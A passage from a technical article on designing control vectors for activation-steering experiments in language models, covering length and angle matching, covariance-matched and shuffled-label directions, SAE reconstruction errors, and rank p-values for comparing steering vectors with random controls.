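If the differences each have length L and their average cosine similarity with the resulting vector is 0.9, the vector is 0.9L long. If the average is 0.2, it is only 0.2L long, and a steering strength of 1 shifts the activations less than a quarter as far.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured these lengths in Llama 2-7B-Chat for 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality, with 500 pairs each. The individual differences were longer on average in the datasets where steering worked reliably, which explains some of the variation between vectors, but cancellation explains more. When Braun divided the differences by the length of the averaged vector, the datasets separated visibly by how well steering worked, because the pairs in the less steerable datasets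 agreed less in direction.

Cancellation also affects vectors built from unrelated contrasts. A refusal vector and a cooking vector added at the same α may have very different lengths, so the comparison is unfair unless the researcher rescales one to match the other.

The alternative is to set the length as a fraction of the activation's length. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, did this for vectors covering 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as hardiness and helplessness. They added

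δ = α × n̄ × v/‖v‖

where n̄ is the average length of the activations at that layer, measured on the model's unsteered answers. They used α of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, which would turn a perpendicular activation by about 6, 14 and 27 degrees. A given α then means a similar push in every model and layer. The matched control needs only a random direction in place of v/‖v‖.

Setting the length this way also hides the original length of v, which can help show whether v is just noise. If the 500 differences pointed in unrelated directions, their average would still have a length of about L/√500, or 0.045L, all of it from sampling noise. Rescaling would turn that average into a full-strength steering vector in an arbitrary direction. Reporting the original length of v next to the rescaled result lets readers notice this. Neither method shows whether the model ever makes a change of that size by itself,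 which Shih and colleagues tested by comparing their vectors with natural differences between runs.

### Tokens and layers

Activations at different tokens can have very different lengths. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured this variation in seven language models, three quarters of the way through the layers. The table gives the standard deviation of the length as a percentage of its mean, averaged over ten kinds of text.

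| Tokens measured | Gemma 2 9B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 21.1 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Final token of the prompt | 52.7 | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| Whole prompt | 99.6 | 478.8 | 140.0 |

The very large figures for Llama and Qwen in the bottom row come largely from the start of the prompt, where the first token can have a far longer activation than the rest and inflate the average. Suppose a prompt has 99 tokens with activations of length 50 and a first token of length 5,000. The average is 99.5, so a push of "half the average length" is about as long as a typical activation and turns it by 45 degrees instead of the intended 27. Scherbakov and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over the model's answers.

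A control vector with the same length at every token gives a fair comparison if the steering vector also has a single length. Turner and colleagues instead built a separate steering vector for each token position from pairs of short prompts. Both prompts in a pair began with the same start-of-text marker, so the vector at that position was exactly zero. A control with one length for every position would have disturbed a token that the steering vector left unchanged, so they matched the length at each position.

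Differences in vector length can also confound comparisons between layers. Gao and colleagues rescaled their directions from four depths to one reference length, so that a longer vector at some depth couldn't explain a larger effect there. The pull towards the original answer letters still appeared mainly in the later layers. Activations tend to get longer with depth, so a vector of the same length is smaller relative to the activations in later layers, and a larger relative intervention can't explain the late effect.

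When a researcher steers at several layers at once, the control needs to match the angles between the steering vectors as well as their lengths, because vectors in the same direction add up from layer to layer. Four vectors of length a in one direction sum to length 4a, while four in independent random directions sum to about 2a, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the squared lengths add. Steering vectors at neighbouring layers are often similar, and then a control with a fresh random direction at each layer is too weak. Applying the same random rotation to all the steering vectors preserves their lengths and the angles between them.

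### Length or angle

Many steering vectors are not perpendicular to the activations, so a random vector of the same length turns the activations by a different angle. With a push of 0.75 again, a steering vector that has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the activation turns it by 30 degrees and makes it 1.42 times as long. At a similarity of −0.3, it turns the activation by 43 degrees and makes it 1.05 times as long. The random vector turns it by 37 degrees and makes it 1.25 times as long in both cases. A random vector of length 0.58 in the first case and 0.92 in the second would match the angles, but the resulting activations would still differ in length from the steered ones.

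The choice depends on the separate effects of angle and length, which Aparin and Gaintseva studied. They trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Rescaling every activation to length 1 lowered the probes' accuracy by at most 0.9 points, while probes given only the length scored between 45% and 58%, near chance. The information about these concepts is therefore almost entirely in the direction of the activation.

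They then steered to a chosen angle. Let r be an activation's length and c its cosine similarity with the concept's direction. The strength that brings the similarity to a target γ is

α = r × (γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

For an activation that starts perpendicular to the direction (c = 0), a target of 0.6 gives α = 0.75r, the same as before. Because the strength adapts to each token, every token reaches the same similarity. A single strength for all tokens could match the average similarity, but the similarities of individual tokens would vary widely around it.

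Finally, they fixed the angle and changed only the length of the steered activations. The table compares activations that keep their original length with ones 1.2 times as long. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and is given as a multiple of the unsteered model's. The behaviour columns give the average change on the targeted tasks, in percentage points.

| Target similarity | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, 1.2 times | Behaviour, original length | Behaviour, 1.2 times |
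|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the behaviour and the length controls stability, because the longer activations cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8 at the strongest setting. The direction of this effect is well supported, since it held in all 70 of their test runs at that setting. But a model with 83 times its normal perplexity is unusable, and the behaviour improved less at that setting than at weaker ones. At a target of 0.3, where steering gave most of its benefit with a tolerable rise in perplexity, the length made almost no difference.

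A steering vector and its control should be treated alike, so if the researcher rescales the steered activations to their original length, the control's activations need the same rescaling. Aparin and Gaintseva got similar results with and without rescaling in ordinary steering with one strength for all tokens. At large angles, however, rescaling could account for a nearly twofold difference in perplexity between a steering vector and its control.

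### Damage to the output

Matching the angle and the length doesn't guarantee the same damage. In a further test, Aparin and Gaintseva kept the length and the similarity with the concept fixed, and rotated the rest of the steered activation by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) towards another direction. Perplexity rose by 15% to 21% when that direction was random, and by 32% to 43% when it was one of the directions along which the model's activations vary most. They tried only two directions of each kind, so the gap is approximate.

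Turner and colleagues' 2023 random-vector test is an early example of this mismatch. They used GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 1,600-dimensional activations, and made a steering vector by subtracting the activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger" at layer 20. As a control, they drew random numbers from a normal distribution and scaled them to match the steering vector's length at each position. At a strength of 1, the random vector made little visible difference to the model's completions. At 10, the strength at which the steering vector worked, the random vector noticeably changed the output, but the text stayed about as coherent as before.

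That resilience is surprising, because they estimated that the vector at strength 10 was nearly ten times as long as the activations. Adding a perpendicular vector of that length turns an activation by 84 degrees, leaving it nearly perpendicular to its original direction. But they added the vector at only two tokens near the start of the prompt, and the model computed the activations for all later tokens as usual. Many later methods add the vector at every generated token, so this result gives little reason to expect the same resilience when models are steered that way.

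Turner and colleagues also ran dozens of prompts and measured how far each vector moved the model's next-token probabilities. They used KL divergence, which is 0 when the steered and unsteered probabilities are identical. The random vector moved them more than the anger vector did. They read this as evidence that the anger vector's effects are more targeted, which is reasonable, but they report no anger score for the random vector, so the test can't give a control share. It does show that equal length can mean unequal disruption. (They also tried a vector built from a nonsense string of letters. At a length comparable to that of the anger vector at strength 1, it disrupted the model's text, which the normal random vector had not done.)

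A formula in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) shows why direction matters for damage. For a small push u, in a setting where the next-token scores respond linearly to the push,

KL ≈ ½ uᵀFu

where the matrix F holds the sensitivity of the output to each direction. The right-hand side equals half the variance of the changes in the scores, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely and a push raises the score of "yes" by 0.4. The variance is 0.04 and the KL divergence is about 0.02. A push twice as long gives 0.08. A push that raises every score equally gives 0, however long it is, because the probabilities don't change.

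The formula makes it simple to match on damage. If the steering vector causes a KL divergence of 0.08 and a random vector of equal length causes 0.02, doubling the random vector's length should bring it to about 0.08. The approximation fails for large pushes, so the researcher has to find the right length by trial and error. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) derives a limit on a steering vector's strength from a cap on the KL divergence, and a researcher could use the same cap to set the length of the control.

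Researchers should measure the damage from steering on text unrelated to the behavior they want to change. A vector meant to produce refusals should change the output on harmful requests, so a KL divergence measured on those requests would include the intended effect as well as the damage. Scaling the random vector to match that KL divergence would make it much larger than the steering vector's side effects justify.

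Length matching should be the default, because it needs no extra measurements and is easy for other researchers to repeat. Damage matching is worth adding when the steering vector harms the model's performance on unrelated text more than the control does. Suppose a vector makes a model less likely to give confident wrong answers but also doubles its perplexity on unrelated text, while a random vector of equal length changes neither. This shows that an arbitrary push of that length isn't enough to reduce confident wrong answers, but the model might still be answering less confidently only because the vector damaged it. A longer random vector that also doubles the perplexity would test this.

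### Matching at more than one strength

A control at a single strength also relies on the assumption that a steering vector has the same kind of effect at every strength and that only the amount changes. This is part of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions and that moving further along a direction adds more of the concept. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a counterexample. Hewitt trained a single vector together with four strengths, and each strength steered the model towards only its own task, one of which was writing with negative sentiment.

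In a second experiment, he trained two vectors to steer towards two different tasks, and their sum steered towards a third, unrelated task. So adding vectors doesn't always combine their effects either, which matters for anyone who steers with several vectors at once but has tested them only separately.

The geometry allows such behaviour because the activation turns towards the steering vector as the strength grows. If the two are perpendicular, it turns by 14 degrees when the added vector is a quarter of the activation's length and by 45 degrees when their lengths are equal. Later layers therefore receive a different direction at each strength and may respond differently. A control share measured at one strength applies only to that strength, and a researcher who rescales a vector to a standard length may change which behaviour it produces.

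Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, whereas a difference-in-means vector comes from ordinary text. He answers this objection by saying that an average of high-dimensional activations is also an odd object, and that anyone who considers it more natural should define "natural". But he accepts that his examples don't rule out directions that act linearly. His result is an existence proof, so it doesn't show how often the effect of an ordinary steering vector changes with strength. A researcher can check this for a particular vector by running it and its control at several strengths and scoring behaviours other than the intended one, since a vector that controls refusals at one strength may control something else at another.

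## Choosing which directions to compare a steering vector with

Even when a control vector has the same length as the steering vector, its direction determines how strict the comparison is. The table lists the usual candidates, roughly from the weakest to the strictest. The controls in the last two rows reuse the steering vector itself to test what produces its effect. The researcher rescales every control to the steering vector's length, except when testing parts of that vector.

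| Control | How to build it | What it rules out if the steering vector passes |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random direction | Draw each entry from a normal distribution | Any push of this length works |
| Covariance-matched random direction | Add up real activations with random weights | Any push along the activations' usual lines of variation works |
| Difference in means with shuffled labels | Assign the same texts to the two sets at random, then subtract the averages | Any split of these texts gives a working vector |
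| Random SAE feature | Pick a feature at random from the dictionary and use its direction | Any learned feature works |
| Unrelated-contrast vector | Apply the same recipe to texts about something else | The recipe or the format of the texts produces the effect |
| Reversed vector | Multiply the steering vector by −1 | The effect is disruption that either sign would cause |
| Parts of the vector | Split the vector and add each part alone | An unintended part carries the effect |

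### Isotropic directions in earlier work

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses grammatical information to predict words. They deleted the directions that a linear probe used to read a property, trained a new probe, and repeated this until no probe did better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. The table gives BERT's accuracy (%) at predicting words that are visible in its input. With nothing deleted, accuracy is 94.1% for the first three properties and 94.0% for the rest, which come from a different dataset.

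| Property | Directions deleted | Accuracy, property deleted | Accuracy, random deletion | Control share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (such as subject or object) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 0.94 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 0.46 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 0.14 |
| Named entity | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 0.13 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | no drop |
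| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | no drop |

Elazar and colleagues count dependency labels among the properties that matter for predicting words, but deleting the same number of random directions produces 94% of the drop in accuracy. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 directions leaves only 30, and almost any prediction would fail. The evidence is better for named entities and for parts of speech with 12 tags. Deleting phrase boundaries did not hurt word prediction, although probes could read them with at least 83% accuracy.

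Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Random deletion lowered accuracy further than the real deletion did, to 4.7% against 8.7% for dependency labels and 4.9% against 14.6% for the 45 tags. The researchers conclude that this method can't link those properties to BERT's behaviour. But the control left almost nothing to compare, because it deleted 779 random directions for dependency labels, more than the 768 that exist, and 765 for the 45 tags.

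A more precise method deletes one direction per label, the difference between that label's average activation and the average of the rest. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 79.5% for dependency labels, 65.4% for the 45 tags and 86.9% for the 12 tags. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points, so the control share is about 0.01 in each case. This is much stronger evidence, but the control is now weak, because 45 random directions hold only about 6% of an activation's squared length on average. Directions built the same way from shuffled labels would be a harder test.

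Even when the control deletes as many directions as the real intervention, both deletions can look harmless. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data where the answer depends by construction on two features. Deleting both features moved one model's accuracy from 79.8% to 80.1%. Deleting the directions that encode the answer itself lowered that model's accuracy by only 1.6 points. The model can't judge correctly without representing the answer, so the deletion must have missed copies of it. When Rozanova and colleagues instead kept only a few random directions, three were sometimes enough to match the full model's accuracy and sometimes gave far lower accuracy, so they warn against relying on a single random baseline.

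*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), an early steering study, included a random direction as a baseline. It made LLaMA-7B more truthful by shifting the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention module, along a chosen direction. The study's score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model that always answers "I have no comment" scores poorly. The score was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with a random direction and 42.3% with difference-in-means vectors. The control share, the random direction's gain divided by the difference-in-means gain, was 0.06.

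They tuned the strength separately for each kind of direction, which is fair to the control. But they measured strength in standard deviations of the activations along the direction, so the same strength gives a smaller push along directions where the activations vary less. On ordinary text, the random push caused a KL divergence of 0.02, compared with 0.27 for the difference-in-means push. Part of the gap in truthfulness may therefore come from the difference in push size.

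The random-plane test in *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) has a similar weakness. The method controls refusal by rotating activations within a plane. One axis is the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests, and the other is the direction in which that difference varies most across layers. Rotating to different angles moved the six models between refusing and complying, though the effect on Gemma-2-9B was weak. When both axes were random, five models showed little or no effect, while Qwen2.5-3B changed erratically and often produced incoherent text.

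This result was likely from the geometry alone, because a rotation changes only the part of an activation that lies in the plane. In a model with 3,584-dimensional activations, a random plane holds on average 2/3,584 of an activation's squared length. That part is about 2.4% as long as the activation, so rotating it moves the activation by at most about 4.7% of its length. The refusal plane probably holds more, since harmful and harmless requests separate along it. The test shows that the rotation procedure doesn't change refusals by itself, but a random change as large as the one made by rotating in the refusal plane might still change them.

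### The case of the SAE errors

A sparse autoencoder never reproduces an activation exactly. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, tested whether its errors do more harm than random errors of the same length. He replaced the activations of GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, one layer at a time, over 2 million tokens. He measured the harm by KL divergence:

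KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) ln( P(t) / Q(t) )

P(t) is the probability that the intact model gives to t as the next token, and Q(t) is the probability that the altered model gives to it. If the intact model gives two tokens 50% each and the altered model gives them 60% and 40%, the KL divergence is 0.02. If the altered model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51.

For the control, Gurnee moved each activation the same distance as its SAE reconstruction did, but in an isotropic random direction. The reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random moves, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Because reconstructions tend to be too short, he also tested the changes of length and direction separately. Giving the original activation the reconstruction's length had almost no effect, and correcting the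 reconstruction's length didn't reduce the KL divergence, so the change of direction was responsible. He took this as a sign that SAEs make systematic errors and may miss important parts of what the model represents.

One proposed explanation is that the baseline was bad. Suppose the activations use only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the later layers mostly ignore the others. An isotropic error then has half of its squared length in the ignored dimensions. Because the KL divergence of a small push grows with its squared length, this error causes about half as much KL divergence as an error of the same length confined to the 500 used dimensions. By the same reasoning, GPT-2 small would have to use roughly 170 to 350 of its 768 dimensions to produce ratios of 4.5 to 2.2 between the two kinds of error. This rough estimate shows that uneven activations alone could explain the result.

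A commenter on the post suggested that the result might favour SAEs. They argued that if later layers read particular feature directions and filter out small disturbances, a random error is spread too thinly across those directions to matter, while an error along real features changes a few of them a lot. Gurnee replied that every reconstruction should then be unusually harmful. But he had compared individual reconstructions with 500 random errors each, and the harm from many was within the normal range, while the harm from others was far outside it.

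*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the comparison with better random directions. Heimersheim and a colleague had earlier generated random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and pushed each real activation towards one of these. The direction of each push was the random activation minus the real one, so the push partly erased the real activation. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two random activations as the direction, and also tried the difference between two real activations.

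The SAE errors and the new baseline directions had nearly the same effect, and both changed the model's predictions more than isotropic directions did. Both had smaller effects than the earlier pushes, which suggests that erasing the original activation had inflated the earlier results. Lee and Heimersheim plot the KL divergences instead of tabulating them, but those for the SAE errors and the new baseline are nearly level at layer 6. The control share there is close to 1, whereas Gurnee's ratios imply a control share of 0.22 to 0.45 for the isotropic baseline. At other layers, the SAE errors and the new baseline agreed less closely, and the pattern was less clear in individual cases than in the averages.

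Other work supports part of each position. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the SAE's error vector and over 90% of its length. The errors are therefore systematic, as Gurnee thought, even if they do no more harm than a realistic random error. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested pushing activations towards artificial ones built from SAE features. Artificial activations with realistic statistics behaved more like real ones. But they lacked the plateaus around real activations, regions where small changes barely affect the output, so even a control built from learned features misses some of the structure of real activations.

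### Drawing a covariance-matched direction

1. Run the model on ordinary text and record the activations x₁, …, xₙ at the layer where the steering vector goes in. Leave out the first token of each text.
2. Compute the average activation x̄ and subtract it from each.
3. Draw n independent numbers g₁, …, gₙ from a standard normal distribution and compute u = (1/√n) Σᵢ gᵢ(xᵢ − x̄).
4. Rescale u to the length of the steering vector, and repeat from step 3 for further draws.

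The vector u has exactly the covariance of the recorded activations and can be drawn without factorising a matrix. There should be many more activations than dimensions, because u can only point in directions in which the recorded activations vary. The first token's activation can have such a large norm compared with the rest that including it would make nearly every draw of u point along it.

Subtracting the average removes the component that all the draws share. Lee and Heimersheim's difference between two generated activations has the same effect, because the averages cancel. Taking the difference doubles the covariance, but rescaling removes the factor of two. The difference between two real activations from unrelated texts is even simpler, and it worked about equally well in their test.

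### Controls from the same texts, dictionary or recipe

A difference in means computed with shuffled labels has a similar distribution to a covariance-matched random direction, except that the covariance comes from the texts used to build the steering vector. It therefore reflects whatever varies most in those texts, such as topic or length. If these shuffled-label vectors also produce the behaviour, the labels contributed little to the steering vector's effect.

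When texts come in pairs, swapping the labels within randomly chosen pairs can produce a control close to the steering vector. Each swap only reverses that pair's difference, so if all the differences point the same way, their average stays on the same line, and rescaling it gives back the steering vector or its exact reverse. In general, the control's typical cosine similarity with the steering vector, ignoring sign, is about as large as that of the individual differences, so at 0.9 the control is nearly the steering vector or its reverse. Shuffling labels across all the texts reduces this overlap. The squared similarity then averages about the share of the texts' variance that lies along the steering vector, so a share of 5% gives a typical similarity of 0.22.

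Lee and Heimersheim drew random SAE features from those that were active somewhere in their data but not in the text being processed. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, these directions all affected the output more than isotropic random directions did. Whether they also had more effect than covariance-matched random directions depended on the SAE, and SAEs with fewer active features per token had more influential directions. This control is therefore stricter with some SAEs than with others, so researchers should report which SAE they used and how sparse it is.

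In *stefanhex's Shortform*, a page of informal notes, Heimersheim describes a related result by a researcher he mentored. It uses a measure of how unevenly a model's output responds to pushes in different directions. The measure equals 2 when no direction is special and was about 2.3 for steering vectors and SAE features, while random directions and the main directions of variation did not stand out. This suggests that learned features are a stricter control than covariance-matched directions, though Heimersheim warns that optimising for the measure produces pathological directions.

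An unrelated-contrast vector differs from the steering vector only in the concept. For example, if one side of every set of texts ends with the answer "A", vectors for unrelated behaviours will all push towards "A". The control needs the same format and number of texts as the steering vector, and preferably several unrelated topics, because one topic may turn out to be related. In the Qwen experiment by Shih and colleagues, this control outscored the steering vector, but a random direction did not.

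### Reversing or splitting the vector

The reversed vector matches the steering vector in more ways than a random direction does. It has the same length, lies along the same line and, for small pushes, causes the same KL divergence, because that depends on the square of the push. If steering works by general disruption, both signs should move the behaviour the same way. Let E₊ and E₋ be the changes in the behaviour from adding and subtracting the vector. Then

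signed effect = (E₊ − E₋) / 2

shared effect = (E₊ + E₋) / 2

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the signed effect at strength 16 is 20.7 percentage points and the shared effect is −3.6. At strength 32, steering with the two signs of the vector changes the behaviour by +26.1 and −32.7 points, so the signed effect (half the difference) is 29.4 and the shared effect (the average) is −3.3. Nearly all of the growth with strength is in the signed effect, as expected if the direction controls the behaviour. But the effect of an unintended component of the vector would also reverse with the sign, so this test can't show which concept the vector carries. It is also uninformative if the behaviour starts near 0% or 100%, because one sign then can't change it much further.

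Splitting the vector tests for an unintended component directly. If w is a suspect direction of length 1, such as one that favours a particular answer letter, then

v = (v·w)w + [v − (v·w)w]

The researcher splits the steering vector into a part along w and a part perpendicular to it, adds each part alone at its own length, and compares their effects with that of the whole vector. Gao and colleagues used this kind of split to isolate the part of their vector that pulled towards the original letters. That part was only 39% as long as the whole vector, so its effect came from its direction. Rescaling each part to full length instead tests what it could do if it were larger.

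Vu and Nguyen kept the refusal direction and replaced only the second axis of their steering plane with a random one. Qwen2.5-7B still responded robustly, so the refusal direction was enough for that model. Llama-3.2-3B also responded clearly, but at shifted angles. Steering worked noticeably worse on most of the models, which suggests that the second axis contributes to the control. Because later layers are nonlinear, the effects of a vector's two parts need not add up to the effect of the whole vector, so a vector can work even if neither part works alone.

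### Weak controls and strict controls

A weak control makes a steering method look more effective than it is. Almost any vector built from real activations will have a larger effect than an isotropic direction, since it lies where activations vary and later layers are likely to respond. A control that moves the behaviour the wrong way exaggerates the method's effect even more. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, upward steering at strength 8 gave a significantly higher score than the random direction, but not than no steering. The random direction had probably lowered the score, as it did at higher strengths, which made the effect of upward steering look larger.

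A strict control can hide a real effect if it contains the concept being tested. Elazar and colleagues recommend Hewitt and Liang's control task for ordinary probes but argue that it is unsuitable for amnesic probing. Its labels are random but fixed for each word, so deleting the directions that predict them would delete information about which word it is, which BERT needs to predict the word. The damage would be large whether or not BERT uses parts of speech. Similarly, a covariance-matched control for a sentiment vector may carry a good deal of sentiment if the recorded texts are film reviews, where sentiment varies strongly.

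Making the control perpendicular to the steering vector removes the most obvious overlap, but the control may still contain some of the concept, because a concept can extend over several directions. Li, Patel and colleagues trained a second truth probe that had to be perpendicular to the first, and it still did better than chance.

A better check is to draw many controls and compare each one's effect with its cosine similarity to the steering vector. If the effect rises with similarity and is near zero for controls with no similarity, overlap with the steering vector explains why the controls work, and the steering effect may well be specific. If controls with no similarity work just as well, either the behaviour responds to many different perturbations or other directions also represent the concept. Testing the controls on unrelated behaviours helps separate these cases, because perturbations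 that disrupt the model generally should change those behaviours too.

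## Calculating how much of a steering effect the control reproduces

A control share calculated from one random vector could be very different for another. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the one random vector caused a 6.58-point fall, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 11.2 points. That interval reflects variation between 100 random seeds, all run with the same vector. More seeds would narrow it, but only testing more random vectors would show how much the effect varies between directions.

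### Plotting the controls

1. Before looking at any results, choose the kind of control, the number of draws K, the prompts, the strengths and the scoring rule.
2. Draw K control vectors and match their size to the steering vector's.
3. Run the unsteered model, the steering vector and every control on the same prompts, at every strength and with both signs.
4. At each strength, subtract the unsteered score from the others and plot all K control effects as separate points, with the steering vector's effect on the same axis.
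5. Calculate the control share for the average control and for a strong one, such as the 95th percentile. Then count the controls that did at least as well as the steering vector.

The average and the 95th percentile can give very different impressions. *SteerCheck* steered Qwen3-14B with a vector meant to make it less sycophantic and measured the change in the model's preference between two answers. It drew 320 controls of each of three kinds and adjusted the strength of every vector so that all caused about the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. The steering vector's effect was 4.23.

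| Kind of control | 95th-percentile effect | Control share at that percentile | Controls that beat the steering vector | Spread of cosine similarity with it (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0.56 | 0 of 320 | 0.01 |
| Random mix of the activations' eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0.91 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 |
| Labels swapped within random pairs | 4.12 | 0.97 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 |

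The average isotropic control had an effect of 1.12, a control share of 0.26, but one in twenty reproduced more than half of the steering effect. An isotropic draw is equally likely to be a vector or its reverse, so effects that depend on the sign should cancel out in the average. An average well above zero therefore suggests that pushes of this size raise the score whatever their direction. If every control moves the behaviour a lot but half move it up and half move it down, the average share is near zero and the problem is visible only in the plot.

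Only four of the 960 controls beat the steering vector, but many others came close. All four had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with the steering vector, so they are weak evidence that unrelated directions work as well. But directions with a similarity of only about 0.3 produced 73% of the effect. This analysis covers one behaviour at one layer of one model.

*Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows the value of plotting the full range. The researchers steered two models that diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays and compared the selected vectors with 20 random ones at the same layer and scale. For one model, CheXOne, the F1 results for all three selected vectors fell within or near the random range. F1 combines the share of pneumonia cases caught with the share of pneumonia diagnoses that are correct, at a fixed cut-off. Any vector that raises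 or lowers all of a model's scores can change F1 without making the diagnoses better, so the researchers were cautious even about a vector for the other model, MedGemma, that did beat its random controls.

### How many controls to draw

If the steering vector were no better than a control, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all K + 1 vectors. Let b be the number of controls that do at least as well as the steering vector. The rank p-value is

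p = (1 + b) / (K + 1)

The 1 in the numerator counts the steering vector. Leaving the vector out gives a p-value of b/K, which is zero whenever it ranks above every random direction. This error understates p-values by about 1/K, and Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found it throughout published genomics research.

A steering vector that beats all K controls has a p-value of 1/(K + 1), the lowest possible. The table also gives the lowest possible p-value after testing against three kinds of control and applying Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest of the three p-values by three.

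| Controls drawn | Smallest possible p-value | Smallest after correcting for three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 320 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

*SteerCheck* ran into this limit. It aimed for a corrected p-value below 0.01 but started with 100 draws of each kind, which can't give less than 3/101, or 0.03, so it increased the number to 320. The steering vector then passed against the isotropic controls and the main directions of variation, both at 0.009, but failed against the label swaps, at 5/321, or 0.016.

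Percentiles estimated from a small set of controls are also unreliable. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared difference-in-means vectors with 20 controls of each of three kinds, and counted how often the steering vector beat the controls' 97.5th percentile. With 20 controls, the usual methods place that percentile between the strongest and second-strongest control, so a new control of the same kind would beat it between 5% and 10% of the time instead of 2.5%. Raj therefore treats these counts as descriptive, not as significance tests.

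Evidence for a steering effect can be strong even when five controls give a p-value of 0.17. If the controls have effects between −0.2 and 0.2 and the steering vector's effect is 4, we wouldn't expect a sixth control to reach 4. That judgement depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution, which the rank p-value doesn't require. The rank p-value does require the steering vector to be interchangeable with the controls if the claim is false. This is plausible for shuffled labels, but a difference in means is not an isotropic draw, so with isotropic controls the p-value only measures how unusual the vector is among arbitrary directions.

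### Searching over layers and strengths

Researchers usually try a steering vector at several layers and strengths and report the best result, which inflates the reported effect even when the vector does nothing. Suppose they try 40 settings, and the results are independent draws from a normal distribution. The chance that one result is less than z standard deviations above the mean is Φ(z), so the chance that all 40 are is Φ(z)^40. On average, the best of the 40 is about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean.

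Suppose a model refuses 20% of requests at every steering setting, and we test each setting on 100 prompts. The number of refusals has a standard deviation of 4, so the best of 40 settings will have about 29 refusals. A control run once, at the winning setting, will have about 20. The control share is then 0, which suggests that the steering vector has a real and specific effect, even though all nine extra refusals are noise. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the best of 40 such settings would be significant 87% of the time.

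To correct for this, the researcher runs each control at all 40 settings, keeps its best result, and ranks the steering vector's best result among the controls' bests. In practice, the inflation is smaller than 2.2 standard deviations because neighbouring layers and strengths give similar results. Repeating the search for each control accounts for this similarity automatically, because the controls' results are correlated in much the same way.

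*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applies this idea to a search over features. The researchers looked for the SAE feature whose average activation differed most between two sets of texts, and found a difference of 31.55. They then shuffled the labels 200 times and repeated the search each time. The largest differences from these shuffles averaged 1.43, and none reached 31.55, so the rank p-value is 1/201, or 0.005. Comparing 31.55 with a typical feature's differences under shuffled labels would not have accounted for choosing the largest difference among many features.

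Raj tried every layer at two strengths and then nine layers at eight strengths, more than 100 settings in all. He chose among them on validation data, then measured the effect of the chosen settings on new questions. The average rise in the probability of the intended answer was 0.125 on the validation data and 0.124 on the new questions, so noise had hardly inflated the results. But held-out data doesn't make the comparison with a control fair, because a random vector can also have a real effect at some layer and strength, and that effect will also appear on new questions. A fair comparison would also choose each control's best setting on the validation data.

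Raj tested the controls only at the layers chosen for the steering vectors. All three kinds of control had average effects close to zero, so searching for the controls' best layers would probably not have closed the average gap. This is less certain for individual vectors, because in one of the three comparisons, the steering vector beat the controls' 97.5th percentile at only 72.5% of the 109 settings Raj tested.

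Searching 40 settings on 100 prompts takes 4,000 runs for the steering vector and another 76,000 for 19 controls. Fixing the settings in advance avoids this search. Gao and colleagues steered at the layer nearest 75% of the model's depth, with a strength of 0.8, in all four of their main models. *SteerCheck* searched for each vector's strength, but only to reach the chosen KL divergence on unrelated prompts, so no vector, real or random, could gain from a strength that happened to suit the behaviour.

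### Incoherent output

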